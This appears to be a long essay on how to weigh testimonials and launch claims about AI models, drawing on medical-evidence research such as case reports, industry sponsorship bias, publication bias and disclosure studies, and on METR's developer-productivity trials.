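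Some case reports can prove causation without follow-up. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, give the example of a kidney stone made almost entirely of a drug the patient had taken. The stone could not have formed without the drug, so one well-documented case proves that the drug can cause kidney stones. It can't show how often the drug does so, and Aronson and Hauben add that measuring the risk takes further studies.

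### Effects too large to be chance

A single success can also be convincing when it would have been very unlikely without the treatment. *When are randomised trials unnecessary?* (Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues, 2007) describes a child with a plastic bead stuck high in one nostril. A nurse suggested the "mother's kiss," in which the mother blows into the child's mouth while someone holds the clear nostril shut. The bead came out within ten seconds.

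Glasziou and colleagues compared the rate of success during treatment with the rate before it. If the bead had been stuck for two hours, it had stayed put through 720 periods of ten seconds. They counted this as half a success in 720 periods instead of none, to avoid dividing by zero:

rate ratio = (1/1) / (0.5/720) = 1,440

They suggested that a ratio above 10 is very likely to reflect a real effect if the result would also have less than a 1% probability of occurring by chance. At lower ratios, hidden differences between cases can badly distort the result. Observational studies misled doctors about hormone replacement therapy and beta carotene, where the apparent effects were only about twofold.

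The method works best when the problem is stable. A bead doesn't usually fall out by itself, but migraines come and go, so a good week after a new pill is very weak evidence that the pill worked. Glasziou and colleagues also warned that the figure of 1,440 was probably too high, because people tend to report successes and forget failures. The only case series they found had 15 successes in 19 children, so the mother's kiss clearly works but fails about a fifth of the time, which the one impressive case couldn't show.

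Pereira, Horwitz and Ioannidis (2012), in *Empirical Evaluation of Very Large Treatment Effects of Medical Interventions*, give a reason to be careful with big effects, even in randomized trials. They searched Cochrane's database for trials in which the treatment changed the odds of an outcome at least fivefold. The Los Angeles Times' *Striking study results, little reliability* (2012) reports that the search covered 228,220 trials on more than 85,000 topics. When the first trial on a topic found a very large effect, combining it with other trials made the effect smaller in 90% of cases. The median odds ratio fell from 11.88 to 4.20.

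Most of those trials were small, with a median of only 18 patients who had the outcome. In a small trial, chance can make the result much too high or too low, so anyone who picks out the most extreme results will mostly pick trials that were lucky. A developer who prints the five best customer stories is selecting in the same way, so a reader should expect the typical customer to benefit less than the customers in those stories.

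Some large treatment effects hold up. Medical Xpress' *Most large treatment effects of medical interventions come from small studies* (2012) reports that researchers found only one treatment in the whole database with a large survival benefit and no major concerns about the evidence. The treatment was extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood of newborns whose lungs are failing. Worrall had used ECMO to argue against needless trials. He thought the evidence was already good enough because doctors believed that about 80% of such babies died under standard care, and most of the first babies on ECMO lived.

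Worrall was right that ECMO worked, but the benefit was a good deal smaller than the early results implied. In a British trial of 185 babies, published in 1996, 59% died under standard care and 32% died in the ECMO group, which is still a very large benefit. A reasonable default is to expect that an honest testimonial about a new model will likewise be right about the direction of an effect and too optimistic about its size.

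### What one success can show about a model

One verified success is enough to establish a developer's claim that its model did something once, but it gives almost no information about how often the model succeeds. If a model succeeds at a task 1% of the time, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 300 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, and the developer can then describe that success on its launch page. But to show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds at least 99% of the time, a tester needs about 300 attempts with no failures.

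Even if a reader knows that the model had only one attempt at a task chosen in advance, a pass rules out only very low success rates. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would still pass such a test one time in 20.

Reliability matters less when the output is easy to check. A model that finds a correct proof once in 300 attempts is useful if a computer can discard the other 299. The same success rate would make it useless for medical advice, where a patient may not find out that an answer was wrong until it is too late. An impressive mathematical result is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well at work that is hard to check.

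Even a very large effect doesn't show that one model beats another. Glasziou and colleagues make a similar point about an operation for severe heartburn, after which the share of patients with abnormal test results fell from 95% to 5%. The operation obviously worked, but they thought only randomized trials could show whether it worked better than drugs. Stripe's migration may similarly show that Fable 5 can do the job without showing that Astra can't.

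The time a programming task takes varies a lot from one occasion to the next, so time savings are more like migraines than like the stuck bead Glasziou and colleagues describe. People reported gains of 1.3 to about 4 times in METR's survey and the Mythos Preview system card. These are well below a ratio of 10, so anecdotes can't separate them from differences between tasks or from a programmer's enthusiasm. Stripe's claim is large enough, since the ratio is 40 if a team would have needed two months (40 working days) and Fable 5 took one day. But the two months are only an estimate, whereas the bead had actually stayed in place for hours.

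A single result is most informative about the overall pace of progress when people had made forecasts about it. The most striking recent example is also the clearest case of a checkable result, an output that others can verify without trusting the person who reports it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was the most famous open problem in mathematics until November 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved it.

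On its own, the announcement had obvious weaknesses. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong. Alpöge worked for the company whose product he was praising, and he made the announcement the day after its stock-market debut. But he was also a serious number theorist with a reputation to lose, and he denied that the timing was a stunt. Readers could have argued at length about how to weigh these facts.

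They stopped mattering within about a day, because Alpöge had released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It ran to 17 million lines. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on 21 November, after checking four things:

1. **The statement means what it should.** The definition of the hypothesis came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it.
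2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same file as a result.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's final theorem was exactly Mathlib's version of the hypothesis.
4. **Every step is valid.** Several proof checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false one.

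The first and third checks are easy to overlook. In April, Logan (2025) offered the Lean community a formalization of the Riemann hypothesis, describing it as complete and free of gaps but not claiming that it was final. The hypothesis remained open for another 19 months. A file can compile and still prove something other than what its title says, so someone has to compare the theorem with the actual conjecture.

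Outsiders could also repeat the work. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports running his own checks on computers at the University of Waterloo, where all 175,187 files compiled and an independently written checker found no errors. He published his scripts so that anyone could rerun the checks. By then, the truth of the theorem did not depend on whether Anthropic was honest, careful or about to sell shares.

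Forecasters had not expected this. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that a panel of skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis might come in 2050. People who held such views had good reason to change their minds about the pace of progress.

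It also helps that the Riemann hypothesis was famous beforehand, because nobody could say that Anthropic had chosen the problem after the fact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that with earlier results one could still ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to suit it. OpenAI's release of about 700 mathematical results in October 2026 was also remarkable, but readers can't work out how often its system succeeds without knowing how many problems the company tried.

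### What the certificate leaves open

The kidney stone in Aronson and Hauben's example contained the drug that caused it. A proof contains no similar trace of who had the ideas, so the Lean certificate shows that the theorem is true but not how much of the work Claude did. A proof checker also can't determine whether a result is new, which matters because some Erdős problems that OpenAI staff credited GPT-5 with solving in October 2025 already had published solutions. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is clearly new. Claude's involvement isn't seriously in doubt either, since Williams estimates that the proof is longer than all the Lean code humans have ever written.

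The bead calculation gives a rate ratio of about 2,900 for the hypothesis. The main advances on Alpöge's timeline took about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November, and the problem had gone unsolved for roughly 1,450 periods of that length. Something clearly changed in the autumn of 2026, but the "treatment" combined an exceptional mathematician, a new model, a large company's computers, and recent mathematics from other people. The first entry on Alpöge's timeline is a result that OpenAI had announced. Mathematicians working without AI may also have been getting closer. Alessandro Maria Masullo had a 940-page draft of a different proof, though he said it was far from ready.

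At least one attempt failed, but the total number of failures is unknown. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) describes how an employee asked Claude to "take a real stab at the Riemann hypothesis." Claude failed, but it improved a related result. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie where the hypothesis predicts, and Claude raised this to 67.2%. Anthropic didn't expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof. The public probably heard about this failure only because it produced something worth announcing. Anthropic had little reason to mention any attempts that produced nothing.

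Alpöge also did not disclose how much computing power the proof took, as the blog Grey Enlightenment points out in *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026). The cost matters because, if the work took millions of dollars of computing, few mathematicians could do anything similar soon. The model was also unreleased, according to Häggström's *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026), so in GRADE's terms the proof is indirect evidence about anything a customer could buy that month.

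The human share of the work is the hardest to judge. Alpöge wrote that he had guided the approach to the right setting, and that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." He credited Claude with a decisive step in the construction and admitted in his note that he hadn't yet mastered large parts of the argument. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have done it alone and that the proof depended on months of guidance from a brilliant mathematician with excellent instincts.

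Both accounts rely on what Alpöge reported about his own work, so on this point the evidence is still a testimonial. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which gives him a reason to credit Claude, but he also has a strong reason to keep some of the credit for himself, having just helped settle the most famous problem in his field. That makes his praise of Claude more believable than most launch-day praise. His account still can't show how far Claude would have got with a less able partner. To find out, someone would have to give the same model and computing budget to several other mathematicians and publish every result, including the failures.

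## Do people with a financial stake report better results?

Levent Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude, but nobody can measure how much that affected his account of the proof. Researchers can measure the effect of money on drug trials because there are thousands of trials and most reports name the funder. They group the trials by funder and count how often the funder's product did better.

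Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored and other studies of drugs and medical devices. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). So if 50 of every 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).

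Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how researchers assigned patients to treatments, kept track of them or chose which outcomes to report. Sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. This counts in the sponsors' favor, but it also means that a reader can't find the bias by looking for poor methods. The conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often than in other studies, so it is safer to rely on the reported numbers than on the written conclusions.

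Sponsors do especially well in the trials that other researchers cite most. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) looked at 600 of these trials. Companies had helped to fund 409, and 364 of those (89%) favored the sponsor's treatment. By itself this is weak evidence of bias, because researchers probably cite successful treatments more, and a company that tested only excellent drugs would also have a very high rate of favorable results.

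### The same drugs under different sponsors

Sponsorship seems to matter much more when two companies' products compete. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* (Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues, 2007) examined 192 randomized trials that compared a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, with another drug. Among the 95 trials that companies funded, the odds that the results favored the test drug, usually the newer of two statins, were about 20 times as high when that drug's maker paid for the trial as when another company did. The odds that the conclusions favored it were about 35 times as high.

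If a drug won 10% of the trials that other companies funded, an odds ratio of 20 would mean that it won 69% of those its own maker funded, which is about seven times the rate rather than 20 times. The estimate is very uncertain, but even the low end of its confidence interval is a large effect. The interval runs from 4.4 to 93, so the drug in this example could be winning anywhere from 33% to 91% of its maker's trials.

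*Industry sponsorship bias in research findings* (Naci, Dias and Ades, 2014) seems to contradict this. It analyzed 183 statin trials, accounting for the drug and dose each group of patients received. A given statin at a given dose lowered cholesterol by about the same amount whoever paid for the trial. The average difference was 1.8 milligrams per deciliter, and zero was well within the margin of uncertainty.

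Both findings can be true, because a sponsor can measure cholesterol accurately and still make its drug look better by testing a strong dose of it against a weak dose of a rival's. Bero and colleagues cite a review in which almost all of the 42 trials comparing statins used doses that weren't equivalent. Lawrence Chan found much the same in AI model launch announcements, where the scores were nearly always correct but the comparisons were often unfair.

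Cholesterol is measured with a blood test, which leaves little room for opinion, but in trials of psychiatric drugs, a psychiatrist or psychologist observes the patient and fills in a rating scale. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials that tested the same pair of psychiatric drugs but had different funders. For example, Wyeth was the only funder of 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. Effexor did better in one of the three trials with other funding.

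Across 509 published trials, Oostrom found that a drug's measured advantage was 49% larger when its maker was involved. Better drugs can't explain the gap, because the comparison was between trials of the same drugs. The gap rose to 83% among trials that companies had funded, probably because rival sponsors bias results in opposite directions. A reader comparing GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1 should therefore look at what both OpenAI and Anthropic published. If each reports that its own model wins, the truth is probably somewhere between their results. If both report the same winner, the reader can be fairly confident in that result.

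### The trials that journals never printed

Drug companies that want approval in the United States have to register their trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and later report the results, good or bad. The FDA's files therefore show what the journals left out. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, used them to trace 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and then searched for a published report of each one:

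| FDA's verdict on the trial | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Of the 51 antidepressant trials with published reports, 48 (94%) looked positive. The FDA judged only 38 of the full 74 trials (51%) to be positive. The average benefit was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals, compared with 0.31 in the FDA's complete data. Antidepressants did beat placebo, but the published reports exaggerated the benefit by about a third.

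The table also gives real likelihood ratios. Positive trials had a 97% chance of being published as positive, and trials that weren't positive had a 31% chance, so a favorable article had a likelihood ratio of about 3.2. That would raise a reader's estimate that the trial was positive from 50% to 76%. Non-publication was much stronger evidence. Trials that weren't positive went unpublished 61% of the time, compared with less than 3% for positive ones, a ratio of about 23 against the drug. But doctors could use this evidence only if they knew the unpublished trial existed, and most had no easy way to find out.

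Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether the companies had held back the bad results or the journals had rejected them. The problem has since become smaller. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis for four newer antidepressants. The share of unsuccessful trials that journals reported accurately had risen from about a tenth to almost half, and the exaggeration had fallen from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations. In between, medical journals had begun requiring researchers to register trials in advance, and a 2007 law had made them report results. Oostrom also found a smaller sponsorship effect after the journals' rule took effect in 2005, though other norms were changing at the same time.

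### How honest numbers end up favorable

Most of this bias doesn't require anyone to falsify data. In *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, Sismondo (2021) lists the choices that let a company improve its chances of a favorable result, including the rival treatment, the dose, the patients, the length of the trial and the outcome that counts as success. Each choice has a counterpart in people's reports about AI models.

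Oostrom found that sponsors tend to test their drugs against weaker competitors. A testimonial about an AI model also involves a comparison, usually with whatever the person used before, which they often don't name. Someone who switches to Fable 5 from a two-year-old model will report a much bigger improvement than someone who switches from the previous month's best model.

The amount of computing a tester uses is the closest equivalent to a dose. Latent Space's reviewers used far more tokens on Astra than most customers would pay for, but they disclosed it. Many insiders don't mention how long they ran a model or how many copies they ran at once, and a customer with an ordinary subscription may get much less impressive results from the same model.

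A company can also choose patients who suit its purpose. In 1996 an analysis without industry sponsorship concluded that St. John's wort, a herbal remedy, helped people with mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then ran a trial and concluded that the herb didn't work for major depression. Critics objected that Pfizer's patients were seriously depressed, and that even the herb's strongest supporters didn't recommend it for such patients. The choice of tasks can affect reports about AI models in the same way. Stripe's codebase is very well suited to trying a large automatic change because it has a huge set of tests. A company with few tests might find the same model much riskier to use.

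Choosing which outcome to report can also make results look better. Of the antidepressant trials that the FDA didn't consider positive, 11 appeared in journals as successes. In all 11, the drug had failed on the outcome that the researchers chose in advance, and the article presented a different result as the main one. Nine of the articles left out the original outcome. Early testers of an AI model rarely announce in advance what would count as success. If the model fails to fix a bug but explains the code well, a tester can sincerely praise the explanation without mentioning the failed fix.

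Unpublished results are probably the largest cause of the sponsorship effect. Oostrom estimated that they could account for 20% to 90% of it, depending on how many trials are missing. Observable differences in trial design, such as dose and the patients' age, accounted for only about 4%, though this estimate was imprecise. Launch pages similarly leave out testers who were disappointed.

A financial stake may also affect how people word their conclusions. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* (2014) reports an exception to the usual pattern, since the independent researchers found larger benefits in these animal experiments. Yet 18 of 19 studies with industry money (95%) reached conclusions that favored the drug, compared with 21 of 28 independent ones (75%). The difference could be due to chance, but it fits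 Cochrane's finding that conclusions in sponsored studies are more favorable than the results justify. In a testimonial, details such as OpenAI's 25-fold cut in delay and the extra memory it required are the equivalent of results. Adjectives are more like conclusions, and a testimonial made up only of adjectives gives readers no results to check them against.

Sismondo argues that "conflict of interest" is often too mild a term, because it suggests that money swayed an independent scientist. Drug companies and their contractors design most of the trials they fund, analyze the data and write the articles, even when academics are listed as authors. Some also mislead readers, as when Forest Laboratories' employees published conclusions about the antidepressant citalopram that the trial data couldn't support. An AI developer similarly controls its launch page, and readers usually can't tell whether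 a customer wrote a quotation unprompted, answered a leading question or approved a sentence the developer had drafted.

### Why 1.27 is not a discount

Cochrane's ratio of 1.27 measures how often studies were favorable, not how much they exaggerated, so dividing an insider's claim by 1.27 won't correct for sponsorship. The ratio also reflects reasons for success other than bias. A company that has a good idea which drugs work will pay for trials of those drugs, and it will get more favorable results even if every trial is fair. Oostrom found that companies do test drugs that are more effective than the ones other funders test, and that they also choose weaker competitors.

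Suppose that independent researchers test drugs of which half are good, and that their trials favor 90% of the good drugs and 20% of the bad ones. Now compare them with two sponsors. One tests equally good drugs but bends its trials, so that half of its bad drugs pass. The other runs fair trials but picks better drugs:

| Who runs the trials | Share of drugs that are good | Bad drugs that pass | Trials that favor the drug | Chance that a drug is good if it passes |
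|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent researchers | 50% | 20% | 55% | 82% |
| Sponsor that bends its trials | 50% | 50% | 70% | 64% |
| Sponsor that picks better drugs | 71% | 20% | 70% | 92% |

Both sponsors get favorable results 1.27 times as often as the independent researchers. But a reader should trust a favorable result from the first sponsor less than one from an independent trial, and a favorable result from the second sponsor more.

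AI developers probably resemble both. They test a model for months before release and can hold back one that disappoints them, so a new model is usually better than the one it replaces. Most early testers would therefore praise it even if they had no stake. Their praise adds little, because readers already expected an improvement.

To separate the two explanations, a reader needs reports on the same product from people with different stakes, as Oostrom had. Simon Willison had no early access to Fable 5 and was still very impressed on the first day, so a wish to please Anthropic can't explain all the enthusiasm. He is only one independent programmer, but a reader can collect more such reports within a week of any launch.

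### What people in AI have to gain or lose

Employees of AI developers often own shares or options in the company. A single post hardly affects the share price, so they would gain little money by lying. Owning shares probably has more effect on what they hope for and notice, and people who expected the company to fail are less likely to have joined. Many of their posts will therefore be sincere but too optimistic.

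The closest medical evidence is about scientists' personal income. *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes* examined 195 drug studies published in 2013. In 132 of them, a lead researcher had financial ties to the drug industry, such as consulting fees. About 78% of those 132 studies had positive results, compared with 52% of the rest, and the link remained after accounting for who had funded each study. The money may not explain the whole difference, since companies also have good reason to hire experts who work on promising drugs.

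Early testers often own no shares in the developer, but they want it to invite them again, and this can affect their reviews even if nobody threatens them. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* (Fugh-Berman, 2013) describes a survey of scientists who had received research gifts, including laboratory materials, equipment and money. About a third said the giver wanted to see any resulting articles before publication. Early access to a model is a similar gift, since it is valuable and the developer can stop providing it. Katie Parrott's mixed review of Astra shows that testers can still criticize. Readers can check whether a reviewer has ever panned a model and still got early access to the next one.

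Reputation can distort reports in either direction. An executive who moved hundreds of programmers to a new model will be embarrassed to admit that it made little difference. Someone who has predicted for years that AI progress would stall has a similar reason to dwell on a new model's failures. AISLE also had a business reason to be skeptical about Mythos.

Ideology is harder to spot than a financial stake because there is no payment to disclose. Some people join AI companies because they believe the technology will transform the world, and they may see each new model as confirmation. Others worry that AI is dangerous and want the public to take its abilities seriously, which also favors dramatic reports. But developers can have a motive to understate a dangerous ability, because admitting to it may oblige them to add expensive safeguards or delay a release. Since an insider's stake can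 favor a higher or lower estimate of what the model can do, a reader should ask which answer would suit the speaker on each point.

### Does it help to admit the stake?

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that almost every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. Disclosure seems harmless, since a listener who knows about a speaker's financial stake can allow for it.

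Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosing a financial stake can make things worse. In their experiment, people estimated the value of a jar of coins they saw only briefly and from a distance, with suggestions from advisers who had looked more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. Advisers who were paid for high estimates exaggerated even more when they had to disclose that incentive. Listeners discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the exaggeration.

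The three researchers offered two explanations for the extra exaggeration. Some advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say. Others may feel that they have given fair warning and no longer owe the listener an unbiased opinion. They tested both explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) and found that showing people biased and unbiased advice at the same time, so that the contrast was explicit, was a remedy.

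Other experiments have found that disclosure helps, but Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of these made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying on purpose. People who praise an AI model mostly believe what they write, so the less encouraging experiments are probably the better guide. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a version with coin jars in which advisers had reputations to protect, as they do in real life. They too warn that compulsory disclosure can backfire, and add that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

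Doctors respond to funding disclosures. In a 2012 experiment, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues wrote summaries of invented drug trials and randomly varied the funding statement and the quality of the methods. The doctors who read them were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when a company had funded the trial as when the US government had. They applied much the same discount to rigorous trials as to weak ones. This is crude, because Naci and colleagues' statin findings suggest that a sponsor's results may need hardly any discount when the measurement is objective and the comparison is fair.

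Disclosure is still useful in reviews of AI models, because without it readers may not know that a reviewer had early access or owns shares. But readers can't work out from "I had early access" how much to discount a review. The 2011 experiment suggests that it is more practical to read each testimonial alongside a report on the same model from someone without that stake.

### Where the comparison with drug trials breaks down

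A sponsored drug trial usually has a control group, a written protocol and an outcome chosen beforehand. In Siena and colleagues' sample, full protocols were available for 92% of the trials funded only by companies, compared with 72% of the others. A testimonial has none of these safeguards, so its bias is probably larger than any the Cochrane review measured.

Some of the medical evidence supports this. Among the company-funded trials in Siena and colleagues' sample, 98% of the non-randomized trials favored the sponsor, compared with 86% of the randomized ones. Bero and colleagues found that well-blinded trials were less likely to favor the test drug. Fugh-Berman reports a larger gap in laboratory research on a group of anemia drugs. Of 34 studies by scientists without industry funding, 32 found that the drugs could trigger cell signals that might encourage tumors. None of the ten researchers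 funded or employed by the manufacturers found this. Ten is a small number, and the two groups may have run different experiments, but a difference of 94% to zero is unlikely to be due to chance.

AI also has no compulsory register like the one that let Turner and colleagues count the missing trials. A developer could make up for this by publishing a list of its early testers before launch, asking them all the same questions, and publishing every answer. If it then quoted five of 50 testers in its announcement, their praise would be far more convincing because readers could see the other 45 answers.

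The biggest difference from drug trials is that claims about AI models are easier to check. A late-stage drug trial costs $35 million on average, according to Oostrom, but anyone with a subscription can give a released AI model the task that an insider described and look at the output. A developer that exaggerates what its model can do should expect customers to notice within days, so it has more reason for restraint than a drug company does. This protection doesn't cover models that the public can't use, or tasks that need a codebase like Stripe's.

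Independent researchers also have much less time to study a model than a drug. Doctors still prescribe Prozac, which the FDA approved in 1987, so even a slow trial of it can be useful. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. A six-month trial of Fable 5 would end after most customers had switched to a newer model.

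## How well do users judge what a model does for them?

A person with nothing to gain can still be wrong about what a model did for them. Even Simon Willison was guessing when he said that hours with Fable 5 felt like days of work, because he never did that work by hand. If most people err in the same direction in such guesses, a hundred independent testimonials will share the error, and neither averaging them nor reading an insider's report alongside an outsider's will remove it.

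To measure the error in users' estimates, researchers have to record both the time people think they saved and the time they actually saved. When METR looked for such evidence in May 2026, it knew of only one study, its own, that had recorded both for the same people using the same measure.

### A coin toss for every task

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe a randomized trial that METR ran with 16 programmers. All of them contributed regularly to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. They had worked on these projects for five years on average, and the average project had 1.1 million lines of code. The trial had five steps:

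1. Each programmer listed real tasks they wanted to do on their project, such as fixing a bug, and split up any that would take more than about two hours.
2. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on that task.
4. They did the work, usually while recording their screens, and logged the time, including any changes that a reviewer asked for.
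5. At the end of the study, they estimated how much AI had changed the time their tasks took.

The developers in METR's trial finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. METR also described the trial to outside experts and asked them to predict the result.

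| Source of the figure | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed afterward that it had saved them 20% of their time. The 95% confidence interval for the measured change runs from +2% to +39%, so the slowdown may have been very small, but even a 2% increase is far from the 20% saving they perceived.

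Self-interest doesn't explain these errors well. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour whatever the result, and they had no launch to promote. The experts were further off than the programmers, even though METR offered them up to $50 or $100 for an accurate prediction.

The 19% comes from a calculation that allows for the difficulty of each task. In the raw averages, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but by chance those tasks were also slightly harder, judging by the programmers' own forecasts. Becker and colleagues therefore fitted this equation:

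log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI)

AI equals 1 if the programmer could use it and 0 otherwise. The change in time is e^β − 1, which came to 0.19.

The programmers logged their own hours, so the measured slowdown also relies on self-report. Becker and colleagues checked the logs against screen recordings. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 24% by the logs and 25% by the recordings. So the programmers could time their work, but they misjudged how long it would have taken without AI.

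### What an error of 1.5 times means

Suppose a task would take 100 minutes without AI. The average programmer in the trial believed that AI cut this to 80 minutes, but it really took 119. The ratio of the two is

1.19 / 0.80 ≈ 1.5

so the work took about one and a half times as long as it seemed to. The same ratio applies to speed. The programmers thought they were 1.25 times as fast with AI (1/0.80), and they were 0.84 times as fast (1/1.19). Using the two ends of the confidence interval for the slowdown gives a ratio between 1.3 and 1.7, and that leaves out the uncertainty in the programmers' average estimate.

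The trial doesn't justify dividing every later claimed speedup by 1.5. It had 16 people, one kind of work and models that are now long out of date. It also doesn't show whether people misjudge by a constant ratio or by a fixed number of minutes. Suppose someone says that a new model makes them three times as fast, so that a 100-minute task takes 33 minutes. If they are off by a ratio of 1.5, the task really takes 50 minutes and they are twice as fast. If they are off by the 39 minutes from the trial, it takes 72 minutes and they are only 1.4 times as fast.

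The error may well shrink when a model makes a very large difference. A programmer can easily mistake a small loss for a small gain, but if a model takes ten minutes to finish a job that has always taken a day, it has obviously saved time. But there is more room for error when nobody has done the job by hand, as with Stripe's migration.

The slowdown is even harder to generalize than the misjudgment. Becker and colleagues found evidence that AI helped less because the programmers knew their projects so well, the projects were large, and the models lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions from Cursor's AI. Someone starting a small project in an unfamiliar language might have been much faster with the same tools.

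### Programmers who would not work without AI

In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment. It began in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. By then many programmers were using agents such as Claude Code, which can carry out a whole task with little help.

The returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time per task when they could use AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more). The new ones took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both estimates suggest a time saving, although neither interval rules out zero, and METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year before. The 19% slowdown applies to early 2025, so quoting it as a description of current tools is a mistake.

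METR also thinks the new figures understate the benefit, because the experiment required people to do about half their tasks without AI, and more of them now refused. Some didn't take part at all. Between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusing easier.

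Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand, and AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. The saving across all ten is 20%, but if the programmer keeps those two out of the experiment, researchers will measure only 5%. METR's second experiment lost enthusiastic AI users, whereas a launch page features them.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to estimate how large the distortion might be. Across all the data, AI saved about 6% of the time. It saved 12% on tasks where programmers had expected it to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD then assumed that half of the programmers and tasks were missing, and that these resembled the most favorable ones in the data. This raised the estimate to about 20%. TFD chose assumptions that would raise the figure and doesn't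 offer it as a best guess. The true saving could still be higher, because cutting a job from 20 hours to two saves 90% of the time, far more than the 25% that TFD estimated for the programmer who gained most.

Turning down paid work because it must be done without AI is also a kind of testimonial. It shows that people value the tools, but it is weak evidence of how much time the tools save. In the first trial, 69% of the programmers kept using Cursor afterward, although AI had slowed most of them down.

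### Three times as fast, twice as valuable

METR's May 2026 survey covered 349 technical workers, including programmers, researchers and company founders. The median respondent reported being 3 times as fast with AI. METR also asked respondents in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times.

Respondents could correctly give both answers. METR (2026) explains why with the example of a programmer who works eight hours a day, split equally between documents and pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). Each document or pull request takes an hour, so the programmer produces four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request, while a document takes as long as before. The programmer still spends four hours on each activity and now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

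The old day's work would take six hours with AI instead of eight, so the programmer does it 1.33 times as fast. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, which makes the programmer 1.5 times as fast. The increase in value lies between these figures. METR's example measures value by the square root of documents times pull requests, so that a second document is worth less to someone who has few pull requests. With that formula, value rises 1.41 times. If a pull request originally took five hours and AI cuts it to one, the gap is much wider:

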